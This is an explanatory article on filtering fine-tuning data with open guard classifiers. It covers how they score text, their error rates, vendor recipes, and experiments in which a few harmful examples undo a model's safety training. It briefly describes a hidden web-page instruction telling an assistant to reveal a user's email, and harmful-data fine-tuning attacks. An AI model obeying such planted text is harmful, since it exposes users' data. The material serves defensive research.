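# Filtering fine-tuning data and rejection samples with open safety classifiers

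## How a safety classifier is used to filter training data

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing language model to a task, a style or a set of rules, using far fewer examples than the original training. The examples are usually pairs of a prompt and a response. Some responses may be unsafe, such as instructions for building a weapon or an answer that encourages self-harm, and a model trained on them may learn to write similar ones. Many developers therefore first run a guard model over the examples and delete those it labels unsafe. A guard model is an openly released classifier, usually itself a fine-tuned language model, that labels a prompt or a response safe or unsafe according to a written list of hazards.

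Developers mostly design guard models to block a user's request or a chatbot's answer while the chatbot is in service. The same classifier runs just as well over a stored dataset, but a wrong label there changes what the next model learns instead of spoiling one conversation.

### What goes into a guard model and what comes out

Meta's Llama Guard set the pattern that most later guard models follow. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an input with four parts: a numbered list of hazards, with a plain-text description of what is safe and unsafe under each; an instruction to classify either the user's message or the assistant's; the conversation itself; and the output format. The model outputs either "safe" or "unsafe", and if "unsafe", adds a second line with the codes of the hazards it found.

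To build the classifier, the Meta team took opening prompts from a public Anthropic dataset and used an internal Llama model to write a mix of compliant and refusing responses. Its in-house red team (people who attack a model to find its faults) then labeled the prompts and responses. The team used three quarters of the 13,997 labeled examples to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

The hazard list is an input that affects the classifier's output. During training, the team sometimes deleted the violated hazard from the list and changed the correct answer to "safe", which taught the classifier to apply only the listed hazards. A developer filtering data can therefore turn off a hazard by leaving it out, but content involving an accidentally omitted hazard will also tend to pass.

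Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* model card, for example, lists fourteen hazards: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, defamation, specialised advice, privacy, intellectual property, indiscriminate weapons, hate, suicide and self-harm, sexual content, elections, and abuse of code interpreters. Thirteen of them come from a taxonomy by MLCommons, an industry consortium that writes AI benchmarks. Many of the definitions cover text that would "enable, encourage, or endorse" a crime. Others are broader, such as "Specialized Advice", which covers responses that contain specialised financial, medical or legal advice. A team fine-tuning a model for clinicians could lose much of its data unless it first removes that category from the list.

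### From two token scores to a keep-or-drop decision

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. When Llama Guard is about to write its answer, only two of those scores matter. Call them $z_{\text{unsafe}}$ and $z_{\text{safe}}$. The usual exponential formula turns them into a probability:

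$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}} + e^{z_{\text{safe}}}}$$

The developer picks a threshold $\tau$ and drops every example with $p_{\text{unsafe}} \geq \tau$. If the "safe" token scores 2 and the "unsafe" token scores 1, then $p_{\text{unsafe}} = 1/(1+e)$, or about 0.27. The developer would keep this example with a threshold of 0.5 but drop it with a threshold of 0.2.

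Inan and colleagues use the probability of the first output token as the score, which works because "safe" and "unsafe" are each a single token for Llama Guard. Meta describes the same method for Llama Guard 3. This probability is normalized over the whole vocabulary rather than over just those two tokens, but the two versions are nearly equal as long as the model gives almost no probability to any other first token.

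Granite Guardian, IBM's family of guard models, uses the same arithmetic with different labels. The code on NVIDIA's *granite-guardian-3.0-8b* page treats "Yes" as the risky token and "No" as the safe one. A sample output on the model-sharing site Hugging Face shows the label "Yes" with a risk probability of 0.995.

Some tools return no score. For example, Mozilla.ai's *Llama Guard* page documents a software wrapper that simply marks a text invalid if the model's output contains the word "unsafe". Filtering with such a wrapper amounts to using a threshold of about 0.5, assuming that the model always writes its likelier word. Qwen3Guard, from the makers of the Qwen models, rates text safe, controversial or unsafe, according to Mozilla.ai's *Qwen3Guard* page. A filter has only two outcomes, so the developer must decide whether to treat controversial examples as safe or unsafe, and that decision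 may matter more than any fine adjustment of $\tau$.

### Three places where a filter can sit

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) means training a model to reproduce given responses to given prompts. For a prompt $x$ and a response made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, training lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to each next token. The sum runs over the response alone. Ant Group's SingGuard Team (2026), in *SingGuard-NSFA*, describe this as the standard form, with the loss on "the assistant response tokens". The prompt supplies context, but the model gets no direct practice in writing it.

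A guard model can filter the pairs at three points, depending on where the responses come from.

**Collected data** consists of public datasets, chat logs and answers by human writers. The filter deletes examples without replacing them, so the dataset shrinks unless the developer finds more.

When training data is synthetic, one model, the teacher, writes the responses used to train another, the student. A deleted response is easy to replace, since the teacher can write another. But many teachers now produce a reasoning trace, the text that a reasoning model writes before its final answer, and not all guard models cover such text. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) say that their own guard model learned from final responses only. They point out that several hundred tokens of deliberation over a harmful request, ending in a refusal, is a different kind of input.

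**The model's own samples.** The developer draws answers from the very model that is about to undergo training, keeps those that the guard model accepts, and trains on them. This is a form of rejection sampling: drawing one or more responses from a model and training only on those that pass a test. (Sampling from a teacher and discarding the failures counts too.)

The yield of rejection sampling depends on the acceptance rate $a$, the probability that the guard model accepts a response sampled for a given prompt. With $k$ independent draws, the chance that at least one response passes is $1-(1-a)^k$. With four draws, that chance is 99.99% for a prompt with $a = 0.9$ but only about 34% for a hard prompt with $a = 0.1$. So even with a perfect guard model, the training set would lean towards prompts that the model being sampled already tended to answer safely.

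### Judging the prompt or judging the response

A developer can use a guard model to classify the prompt, the response or both, and the labels for the two often differ. In an example from the card for NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* (2025), a user writes in Hindi that he needs an AK-47 for self-defence. The assistant declines, says that owning one is illegal in many places, and suggests pepper spray, a personal alarm or a self-defence class. The guard model rates the user's message "unsafe" and the response "safe".

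If a prompt asks for a weapon and the response refuses, a prompt filter would delete the pair and a response filter would keep it. Keeping it is better because SFT trains the model on the refusal, not on the request, so the pair demonstrates how to respond to such requests. A team that filters on prompts alone removes these demonstrations along with the harmful answers.

Prompt filters also miss harmful answers when nothing in the prompt signals the harm. Lenin and colleagues describe a harmless question about how toxic a pesticide is, whose answer turns into a synthesis route several paragraphs down.

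Makers of guard models face the same choice in live products. According to the Llama Guard 4 card on NVIDIA's model site, checking the input catches problems early, while checking the output gives the chatbot a chance to answer an unsafe prompt safely. In some of Meta's internal tests, input filtering reduced violations more than output filtering did, but also raised refusals more.

A classifier asked to label a response may still base its label on the prompt. Lenin and colleagues tested this with 332 pairs of answers, each pair responding to the same prompt, with one answer that turned harmful partway through and one that stayed safe. The first version of their guard model flagged only the harmful answer in 13.9% of pairs, both answers in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe answer, which should sometimes have happened if its labels depended on the answers. The labels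 were evidently based on the shared prompt.

The cause was its training data, in which only 2.2% of the unsafe responses had any safe text before the harm began, so looking at the prompt was good enough. The team corrected much of this by adding 106,043 responses built around the model's own mistakes. They consider the fault specific to streaming guard models, which give a verdict on each token as the response is generated, so Llama Guard and WildGuard may not have it to the same degree. A response filter with this fault works much like a prompt filter, and a developer would not notice without checking the refusals it deleted.

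### Missed harm and false alarms

A false negative is an unsafe example that the guard model labels safe and so leaves in the training data. A false positive is a safe example that it labels unsafe and so removes. Which error is more common depends heavily on how much of the dataset is unsafe before filtering.

In a hypothetical example, a guard model filters 100,000 responses, 2% of which are unsafe. It misses 10% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones.

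- Of the 2,000 unsafe responses, the filter removes 1,800 and leaves 200.
- Of the 98,000 safe responses, it removes 4,900 and leaves 93,100.
- It deletes 6,700 responses altogether, and 4,900 of them, about 73%, were harmless.

Filtering cleans the data quite well, reducing the unsafe share from 2% to about 0.2%. But although the guard model classifies about 95% of responses correctly, most of the responses it deletes are safe, because safe responses outnumber unsafe ones by 49 to 1 in the original data. If 30% of the responses were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, only about 11% of the deleted responses would be safe.

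This is a reason to be careful with published precision, the share of flagged texts that are unsafe. In the six English benchmarks that Lenin and colleagues use, between 16.7% and 57.4% of responses are unsafe. Precision measured on such a mix is a poor guide to precision on a fine-tuning set in which one response in fifty is unsafe.

On Meta's own English test of responses, Llama Guard 3 did slightly better than the invented rates in the example, missing 6.9% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagging 4.0% of the safe ones. The Llama Guard 4 card reports a much worse result on a different in-house test, where the model caught 69% of unsafe English outputs and wrongly flagged 11% of safe ones. At those rates, the filter in the example would leave 620 unsafe responses and delete 10,780 safe ones, so nearly nine in ten of the deleted responses would be harmless. Ordinary training data, with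 its many recipes and spreadsheet questions, would probably produce fewer false positives than a safety test does. Errors tend to cluster in subjects such as drugs, weapons and self-harm, where harmless and harmful texts share a vocabulary.

Lowering the threshold $\tau$ removes more unsafe responses but also more safe ones. The best threshold depends on how much damage a few hundred remaining unsafe responses can do and how useful the deleted safe ones would have been, neither of which can be determined from the error rates alone.

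### The main open guard models in late 2026

Guard models differ considerably in size, labels and language coverage. The benchmark paper *TRACE* (2026) describes WildGuard, from the non-profit research institute Ai2, as judging separately whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal. The refusal label lets a developer count how many refusals a filter would delete. Granite Guardian checks one criterion at a time. According to IBM's documentation, the caller names a criterion, such as "jailbreak" (an attempt to talk a model out of its rules), and the model returns a yes or a no. Ollama, which distributes open models, warns that version 4.1 is meant only for this yes/no mode. OpenRouter's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* (2026) page describes NVIDIA's newer guard model, which labels the prompt and response separately and can write out its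 reasoning on request.

| Guard model | Maker | Size (parameters) | Labels | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Meta | 1B, 8B | safe/unsafe, 14 hazards | 8 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | 12B | safe/unsafe, 14 hazards; text and images | English and 7 others tested |
| WildGuard | Ai2 | 7B | prompt harm, response harm, refusal | English |
| PolyGuard | Carnegie Mellon and Ai2 | 0.5B, 7B, 8B | prompt harm, response harm, refusal | 17 |
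| Granite Guardian 4.1 | IBM | 8B | yes/no on a chosen criterion | English |
| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 | NVIDIA | 8B | safe/unsafe for prompt and for response, 23 hazards | 9 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | NVIDIA | 4B | safe/unsafe for prompt and for response; text and images | 12 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | Alibaba | 0.6B, 4B, 8B | safe/controversial/unsafe, 9 hazards | 119 |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | Astroware AI | 0.8B | safe/unsafe at each response token | English; 17 in a second version |

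Two other releases have no fixed hazard list. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) presents a 3-billion-parameter model that takes its policy as a plain-language question, such as whether a text promotes violence against a protected group. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard comes in 20- and 120-billion-parameter versions. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases gpt-oss-safeguard open source models for flexible AI safety* reports that it interprets a written policy at run time, so the rules can change without retraining. OpenAI recommends this reasoning approach when label quality matters more than speed.

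The time needed to filter a dataset depends heavily on whether the classifier writes out its reasoning. The SingGuard Team tested its own guard models on a single graphics processor, one text at a time. Classification took 45 to 57 milliseconds per text without written reasoning and 3.6 to 7.2 seconds with it. At those speeds, filtering 100,000 responses would take about an hour and a half at most without reasoning and 100 to 200 hours with it, assuming no batching or extra hardware.

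### Why scores from different hazard lists do not compare

The table omits accuracy figures because the classifiers' makers advise against using them to choose between models. NVIDIA's copy of the Llama Guard 4 model card leaves out rival models on the grounds that they follow different safety policies. In describing Llama Guard 3, Meta says a guard model should do better on a test whose policy matches its own.

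In the first Llama Guard results, Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation service each scored higher on their own developer's data. Inan and colleagues measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all thresholds and has a maximum of 1. On responses from Meta's test set, Llama Guard scored 0.953 and OpenAI's service scored 0.769. On OpenAI's dataset, OpenAI's service scored slightly higher, with 0.856 against 0.847 for Llama Guard.

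Two policies can define the same hazard differently, so matching hazard names does not solve the problem. For example, under Meta's 2023 guidelines, if a person expresses an intent to harm themselves, any reply that does not link to health resources is a violation, even if it is entirely supportive. Meta's Llama Guard 3 definition instead covers responses that enable, encourage or endorse self-harm. A supportive reply with no links is therefore unsafe under the first policy and safe under the second, and a guard model that applies either policy correctly will be marked wrong for that reply on a test built for the other.

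Sometimes one classifier's policy leaves out a whole category that another's includes. NVIDIA's 23 hazards include profanity, but a response that is merely rude is safe under HaloGuard 2.0's policy. Lenin and colleagues therefore leave out a toxicity benchmark on which NVIDIA reports a score.

Researchers usually handle differing label sets by reducing them to two labels. *UniGuard* (2026), for example, maps its competitors' labels onto safe and unsafe. This makes the classifiers comparable, but differences in policy then look like errors. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 apparent mistakes by an intermediate version of their guard model. They attributed 66.6% to the model, 19.4% to wrong benchmark labels and 18.1% to policy differences (some cases had two causes). They judged the cases by their own policy, so another team might get different proportions.

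The same guard model's scores can also vary widely between tests. Llama Guard 3 has an F1 score, which combines precision with the share of unsafe texts caught, of 0.939 on Meta's English response test. In the comparison that Lenin and colleagues compiled from other reports, it scores 89.8 out of 100 on one response benchmark and 45.2 on another. A leaderboard is therefore a weak guide to choosing a filter. A few hundred examples from the developer's own dataset, labelled by hand under the rules the developer wants, would be a better guide to which guard model to use and where to set the threshold.

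## What the makers of open models say they filter

Developers of open models usually publish a technical report on how they assembled their fine-tuning data, and a few of these describe a safety filter. The clearest examples are NVIDIA's reports on three Nemotron models, which describe running safety classifiers over the responses used for SFT. Ai2, which makes the Tülu and Olmo models, adds safety examples to its data but describes no guard model among its filters. Reflection AI uses a general-purpose language model to judge the safety data for Beam, its first open model. In describing these steps, neither NVIDIA nor Reflection says how many examples the filter removed or compares models trained with and without it.

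IBM, Meta and Alibaba all release guard models, but that isn't evidence that they use them to filter the training data of their own chat models.

### Filtering, borrowed labels and added refusals

"Safety data" in a report may mean that the developer ran a guard model itself, relied on labels that came with a dataset, or added examples of refusals. Only the first of these checks the exact responses about to be used for training.

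Many public datasets come with safety labels. WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations, has automatic moderation labels, while BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF mark individual answers as safe or unsafe. A developer can select examples by these labels without running a classifier. But the labels reflect someone else's judgement and list of hazards, and language models assigned some of them. According to NVIDIA, for example, Qwen3-235B labelled the synthetic examples in the training set of Nemotron Safety Guard v3.

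Developers now often keep only the prompts from a public dataset and have a teacher model write new responses. The labels on the prompts still apply, but the labels on the old responses don't apply to the new ones.

Adding refusal data, which consists of examples of a model declining harmful requests, doesn't remove harmful answers from the rest of the training mix. Dataset names make this easy to mistake for filtering. Ai2 trained both Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 on prompts from WildGuardMix, the dataset built for training WildGuard, but that doesn't mean it ran WildGuard over the models' training data.

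Some statements about filtering concern privacy. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists kinds of harmful content that Google's models should not produce, such as text promoting suicide. It then describes a filter that removed "certain personal information and other sensitive data". This filter may have caught some harmful text as well, but Google presents it as a guard against privacy violations.

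### One recipe from prompt to training set

*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) gives the fullest account of a recipe that uses a classifier. To illustrate the steps, suppose a user pastes in a web page and asks for a summary, and the page contains a hidden line telling the assistant to reveal the user's email address.

1. **Collecting prompts.** NVIDIA takes prompts from four existing datasets that cover unsafe content and common jailbreaks. It adds synthetic prompts meant to provoke over-refusal (declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one), demographic bias and the copying of copyrighted text. It also adds newer attacks, including instructions hidden in material that the model has to read, as in the example.
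2. **Choosing a type of response.** The choice depends on the prompt's metadata, the safety category that came with it, and several small classifiers that look for things like self-harm risk or embedded instructions. The possible types include offering a helpline, refusing with a short explanation, and answering the harmless part of a request while ignoring the rest. The web page calls for the last of these.
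3. **Writing the reasoning trace.** A model writes a short trace that identifies what may be unsafe about the prompt and what the response must respect. Here it would note the hidden line and the need to ignore it.
4. **Writing the response.** The final response follows from the trace, with as little mention of the safety policy as possible. The user gets a summary of the page.
5. **Filtering.** A content-moderation classifier checks the responses, and NVIDIA drops any that it flags as unsafe. The survivors join a training set of more than 7 million examples.

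This recipe uses the dataset's existing safety category to help decide how the model should respond, then runs a classifier to check the model's response.

The last step catches only responses that the guard model labels unsafe. If the model had refused to summarise the page, that would have been the wrong type of response, but a guard model would normally label the refusal safe and the example would stay in. NVIDIA deals with over-refusal separately, through the prompts in step 1 and a later round of reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses and training favours those that score well.

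NVIDIA doesn't name the classifier or give its threshold. It's also unclear whether the classifier reads the reasoning trace, which the model learns to reproduce along with the response, or whether NVIDIA replaces the responses it drops. If it doesn't replace them, the prompts that most often produce unsafe responses are the most likely to disappear from the training data.

The number of dropped responses would be especially useful because steps 2 to 4 should already make unsafe responses rare, and the rarer they are, the larger the share of the filter's deletions that are mistakes. In the earlier hypothetical example, 2% of responses were unsafe and about 73% of the deleted responses were harmless. If the earlier steps cut the unsafe share to 0.5% and the error rates stayed the same, roughly 92% of the deleted responses would be harmless.

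### How NVIDIA's recipe changed

NVIDIA has kept the classifier but made the steps before it more elaborate. In August 2025, *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) described prompting a model to respond safely, then filtering its outputs "with guard models". The safety set had only about 2,000 examples. By December, in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA was wrapping unsafe prompts in templates that steer the model towards a suitable refusal, such as one that encourages using a suicide prevention helpline. A content-safety classifier then filtered the responses. Nemotron 3 Super replaced the templates with the explicit choice among types of response.

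The report on Nemotron 3 Nano also suggests that NVIDIA applied its content-safety classifier narrowly, since it mentions the classifier only in connection with the dedicated safety data. For general chat, NVIDIA generated new responses to prompts from WildChat and LMSYS, two collections of real conversations, and it describes no safety check on that data. The filters it applied to every kind of data look for malformed examples, repetitive reasoning, and phrases such as "our nation/party" that suggest a political allegiance. If this account is complete, the classifier checked responses from a model steered towards safety but not the chat responses, which were generated without that steering even though real users do ask chatbots for harmful things. The models that generated the chat responses may well have refused most of the harmful requests, but the report doesn't say how often they did.

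### The Tülu and Olmo line

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern for Ai2's later models. Its SFT mix has 939,344 prompts, of which 110,983 (about 12%) come from three safety datasets. One of these, CoCoNot, also covers requests that a model should decline for reasons other than safety, such as being unable to fulfil them. The team kept existing responses written by people or leading models, and had GPT-4o write new ones for the remaining prompts.

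They did remove data, but for reasons other than safety. They dropped empty responses, responses with information about models or their developers, and examples that overlapped with their tests. The overlap check removed 5.4% of the WildChat conversations because they matched prompts in the safety tests and could have made the scores unreliable.

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) carried Tülu 3's practices over to the OLMo 2 models, and *Olmo 3* (2025) replaced them. For the reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, Ai2 reused the safety prompts from Tülu 3 and had the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 write new traces and answers. Its filters for this data cover licences, unfinished reasoning, factual or formal errors, mentions of other developers, repetition, and signs of Chinese political values. None of the filters is a guard model, so a harmful answer from DeepSeek R1 could get through unless it failed for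 some other reason.

A filter unrelated to harm also reduced the amount of safety data. Before training the 32-billion-parameter model, Ai2 removed irrelevant prompts, such as requests to generate a photo, and responses that gave the model a different identity. According to the published counts for the two model sizes, the safety datasets shrank from 89,642 examples to 86,224 (3.8%), while the whole mix shrank by 0.6%. CoCoNot, one of the safety datasets, shrank by 6.6%, probably because it includes prompts like the photo requests to teach text models to decline them.

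Other researchers inherit these choices when they reuse the data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) followed Ai2's procedure for the non-reasoning version of Olmo 3, with an SFT stage of 2.1 million examples, 302,406 of them from WildChat. Its models were therefore also trained on any unsafe answers left in that mix.

### Beam's two-sided judge

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a stricter rule than NVIDIA's. Reflection gives a model its safety policy and a request, then samples several traces and answers. It does rejection sampling with a language model as the judge instead of a guard model, discarding samples that comply with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones. A second model rewrites the remaining traces to read as general reasoning about safety, and Beam trains on the result without seeing the policy.

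Checking for both errors fixes the weakness in the web page example, because a needless refusal would fail the check. A developer could apply much the same rule with WildGuard's three labels by dropping harmful responses and refusals of harmless prompts.

Beam's recipe may also have a gap. In the order Reflection describes, the judge runs before the trace is rewritten, so it never checks the final wording, whereas NVIDIA runs its classifier last.

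In each round, Reflection trained a model, searched for prompts that made it respond harmfully or refuse unnecessarily, and added those prompts to the data for the next round. Safety examples make up 1.62% of the examples in the final SFT mix but only 0.18% of the tokens, because they are short.

### The recipes side by side

"Not stated" in the table means that the developer's description of the data doesn't give the answer.

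| Recipe | Classifier or judge | What it checks | Keep rule | Examples removed for harm | Training with and without the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 2 (2025) | "guard models", not named | responses in the SFT safety data | keep if safe | not stated | not stated |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (2025) | content-safety classifier, not named | responses in the SFT safety data | not stated in detail | not stated | not stated |
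| Nemotron 3 Super (2026) | content-moderation classifier, not named | responses in the SFT safety data | drop if flagged unsafe | not stated | not stated |
| Beam (2026) | language-model judge, not named | sampled traces and answers in the SFT safety data, before rewriting | drop harmful compliance and needless refusals | not stated | not stated |
| Gemma 4 (2026) | not stated | training data | remove certain personal and sensitive data | not stated | not stated |
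| Olmo 3 Think (2025) | no guard model described | – | – | – | tested added safety data, but reported no safety score for that test |
| Tülu 3 (2024, superseded) | no guard model described | – | – | – | tested added safety data only |

### What the developers measured instead

The last column has only two tests, both of added data. Lambert and colleagues retrained their 8-billion-parameter model without the three safety datasets, and its average on six safety benchmarks fell from 93.1 to 74.7. Most of its other scores barely changed. This is good evidence that adding safety examples works. The team didn't remove any examples for being harmful, so the result doesn't show what effect that would have.

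In another run from the same set of experiments, the team left out WildChat, with its 100,000 real conversations, and the safety score rose from 93.1 to 95.2. One explanation is that some of those conversations contained answers a guard model would have caught, but the evidence for this is weak. The run removed harmless conversations along with any harmful ones. Leaving out the mathematics data also raised the score by 0.4 points, and leaving out the synthetic "persona" data raised it by 0.8, though neither dataset has much to do with safety.

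For Olmo 3, Ai2 added up to 100,000 safety examples to a base set of 100,000, and the average score over nine benchmarks rose from 39.2 to 40.9. The benchmarks cover skills such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, so the result shows that the safety data did not reduce general ability on average.

Comparing finished models doesn't help much either, because later training changes the safety score so much. The smallest Tülu 3 model scored 93.1 after SFT and 85.5 at the end of training. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think rose from 68.8 to 83.6 when Ai2 extended its reinforcement learning on prompts for mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. Reflection reports that reinforcement learning made Beam's safety-trained predecessor better at refusing harmful requests and worse at answering harmless ones, and that the next stage partly reversed both changes. Shifts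 of this size could easily hide any effect of filtering the SFT data.

These reports show that some developers filter their safety data, but they offer almost no evidence of how much the filter contributes. Measuring that requires controlled experiments in which researchers train the same model on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data.

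## Cleaning a fine-tuning set that contains harmful examples

Research on fine-tuning services includes the comparison missing from the developers' reports. Customers of these services upload examples, and the provider trains an already safety-trained model on them and returns the result. The provider wants the new model to be as safe as the old one, but the customer's data may contain harmful responses, by accident or on purpose. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) compares the same model trained on such data with and without a guard model's filter, then repeats the test with a guard model that misses more harmful responses.

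Very little harmful data can undo safety training. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, removed most of the safety training of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo with at most 100 harmful examples. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, ten examples were enough, and the fine-tuning cost less than $0.20. The fine-tuned models complied with almost any harmful request, including kinds that the examples did not cover. PureBad, the all-harmful dataset in the later filtering experiments, comes from this work.

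### What a few missed examples do

*Shape it Up!* fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, for ten passes over PureBad. It then gave the model harmful requests from two test sets, AdvBench and HEx-PHI. The safety score is the percentage of responses that GPT-4o judged safe. The filtered runs trained only on the PureBad examples that a guard model labelled safe.

PureBad has 100 examples, according to *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026). Granite Guardian 3.1 2B missed 3% of them and Llama Guard 3 8B missed 18%, so the two filters should have left 3 and 18 harmful examples. (The 2026 paper also ran a version of Llama Guard over PureBad and counted 13 misses, so the exact number depends on the setup.)

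| Training data | Harmful examples left | AdvBench safety score | HEx-PHI safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (untouched model) | 0 | 90.19% | 75.45% |
| PureBad, filtered with Granite Guardian | 3 | 79.23% | 56.36% |
| PureBad, filtered with Llama Guard 3 | 18 | 56.35% | 40.61% |
| PureBad, unfiltered | 100 | 3.27% | 4.85% |

Most of the improvement from 3.27% to 79.23% comes from the filter leaving almost nothing to train on. A perfect filter would have deleted all 100 examples and returned the untouched model, which scores 90.19%. Compared with that model, training on three missed examples lowered the score by 11 points on AdvBench and 19 on HEx-PHI. Training on eighteen missed examples lowered it by about 34 points on each test.

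The damage also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of misses. On AdvBench, the three examples that Granite Guardian missed did 3.7 points of damage each, while the eighteen that Llama Guard missed did an average of 1.9 points each. Switching from Llama Guard to Granite Guardian therefore removed five sixths of the remaining harmful examples but only about two thirds of the damage. This is a rough pattern from one model with a billion parameters, and the two guard models may have missed different kinds of examples. Still, it suggests that a guard model with a false negative rate of a few percent can leave enough harmful examples in the data to matter.

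### When most of the data is useful

The team also ran tests that were more realistic than fine-tuning on three leftover harmful examples. In these tests, the material the customer wants the model to learn is GSM8K, a dataset of school mathematics problems. Some runs also included trusted safe examples, which the provider adds to protect the model. The table gives AdvBench scores for all four combinations, with Granite Guardian as the guard model. The last column shows the paper's own method, which weights parts of a response separately.

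| Customer's data | Trusted safe data added | Unfiltered | Filtered | Weighted by guard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all harmful | no | 3.27% | 79.23% | 89.42% |
| all harmful | yes | 68.65% | 99.23% | 99.62% |
| GSM8K with 5% harmful | no | 4.23% | 55.19% | 95.00% |
| GSM8K and harmful, 9 to 1 | yes, as much as the harmful data | 89.50% | 94.23% | 97.50% |

In the last row, GSM8K, harmful and trusted safe data are mixed at 9:1:1. Filtering gave the best GSM8K accuracy of the eight methods, 35.56%, so removing the harmful data did not impair mathematics learning. But training on the same mixture without a filter already gave 89.50% on AdvBench and 34.95% on GSM8K. Most of the safety came from the trusted safe data, and the filter added about 5 points on AdvBench and 9 on HEx-PHI.

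Some more elaborate defences were slightly safer in this setting. One, LISA, alternates between training on the customer's data and the safe data, and penalises large changes to the model. It scored 96.54% on AdvBench, but its GSM8K accuracy was 16.68%, less than half that of the filtered model.

The third row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on a filter alone. Its dataset is mostly harmless arithmetic with a small amount of harmful data, which a developer would expect a filter to remove. Yet the model trained on the filtered data scored 55.19%, well below the 79.23% scored after filtering a dataset that was harmful throughout. The mathematics training itself may have weakened the model's safety, as harmless data sometimes does, or the filter may have left different numbers of harmful examples in the two runs. The experiment has no run on clean GSM8K data, so its results can't separate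 these explanations.

### Why one verdict per response is not enough

A filter keeps or drops a whole response, but training acts on every token in it. If a response has 150 harmless tokens and 50 harmful ones, keeping it trains the model to write the harmful tokens too, and dropping it loses the harmless ones. Changing the threshold only changes which mixed responses are kept.

Mixing harmful and harmless content also makes the guard model's verdict less reliable, because the model gives a single label to text that supports both labels. The team tested this with versions of PureBad that had mixed responses. Granite Guardian's false negative rate rose from 3% to 34%, and the AdvBench score of the model trained on the filtered data fell from 79.23% to 14.81%.

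Llama Guard 3 8B had a different result on another mixed version of the data. Its false negative rate rose only from 18% to 22%, but the trained model's score fell from 56.35% to 26.92%. Four more missed examples out of 100 probably don't explain a 29-point drop. The content of the missed examples seems to matter as well as their number, so a developer can't predict the drop in score from the false negative rate alone.

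### Weighting the loss by the guard model's score

The method that *Shape it Up!* proposes, dynamic safety shaping, keeps every response in the training set but treats its parts differently.

1. **Score each partial response.** The team divides the response into chunks of $M$ tokens, with $M = 5$ in the main experiments. After each chunk, the guard model receives the prompt and the response up to that point. The chunk's score is $s_k = 1 - p_{\text{unsafe}}$, the probability that the text so far is safe, where $p_{\text{unsafe}}$ is the quantity that an ordinary filter compares with its threshold. On PureBad the average score stays near 0 from beginning to end, and on GSM8K it stays near 1.

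2. **Imitate the safe stretches.** Where $s_k$ is near 1, the model trains on the tokens of the chunk as in ordinary SFT.

3. **Hold the model in place on the unsafe stretches.** Where $s_k$ is near 0, training instead penalises the model for moving away from the original model's predictions. The penalty $D_t$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the probabilities that the new and the original model give to the next token, and it is zero if they agree exactly.

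The loss adds the two parts together:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{chunk } k} \Big[ s_k \big(-\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big) + (1 - s_k)\,\lambda\, D_t \Big]$$

The constant $\lambda$, which the team set to 0.5, controls the strength of the penalty. In a chunk with $s_k = 0.95$, imitation has a weight of 0.95 and the penalty has a weight of 0.025. In a chunk with $s_k = 0.05$, imitation has a weight of 0.05 and the penalty has a weight of 0.475.

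The guard model scores each chunk before reading the rest of the response, so a later harmless passage can't raise the score of an earlier harmful one, though it can change a single verdict on the whole response. The weighted method scored 84.62% on the mixed version of PureBad that reduced the filter's result to 14.81%.

On the original PureBad, the method scored 89.42% on AdvBench and 72.12% on HEx-PHI, close to the untouched model's 90.19% and 75.45%. The team describes this as a 20.41% improvement over filtering, which is the average of two relative gains. In percentage points, the gains are 10.2 on AdvBench and 15.8 on HEx-PHI. PureBad contains nothing worth learning, so the best possible outcome is for training to leave the model unchanged, and the method nearly achieves this.

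The contaminated GSM8K data is a better test because fine-tuning on it can improve the model's maths. Without any trusted safe data, the method scored 95.00% on AdvBench and 36.39% on GSM8K, against 55.19% and 34.65% for the filter. The method may have done better because it uses the harmful examples instead of discarding them. Each one trains the model to stay close to its original behaviour in a harmful context.

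It is harder to tell how much of the gain comes from scoring partial responses. The filtered runs had no penalty for moving away from the original model, and no run filtered whole responses and applied that penalty to the dropped ones. This simpler combination might do almost as well on data where few responses mix safe and harmful text.

There is also a problem with the team's explanation of how the choice of guard model affects the method. They write that safety follows the guard model's false negative rate, but their own results on PureBad don't fit this:

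| Guard model | False negatives on PureBad | AdvBench score with weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 3% | 89.42% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 3% | 85.58% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 15% | 87.88% |
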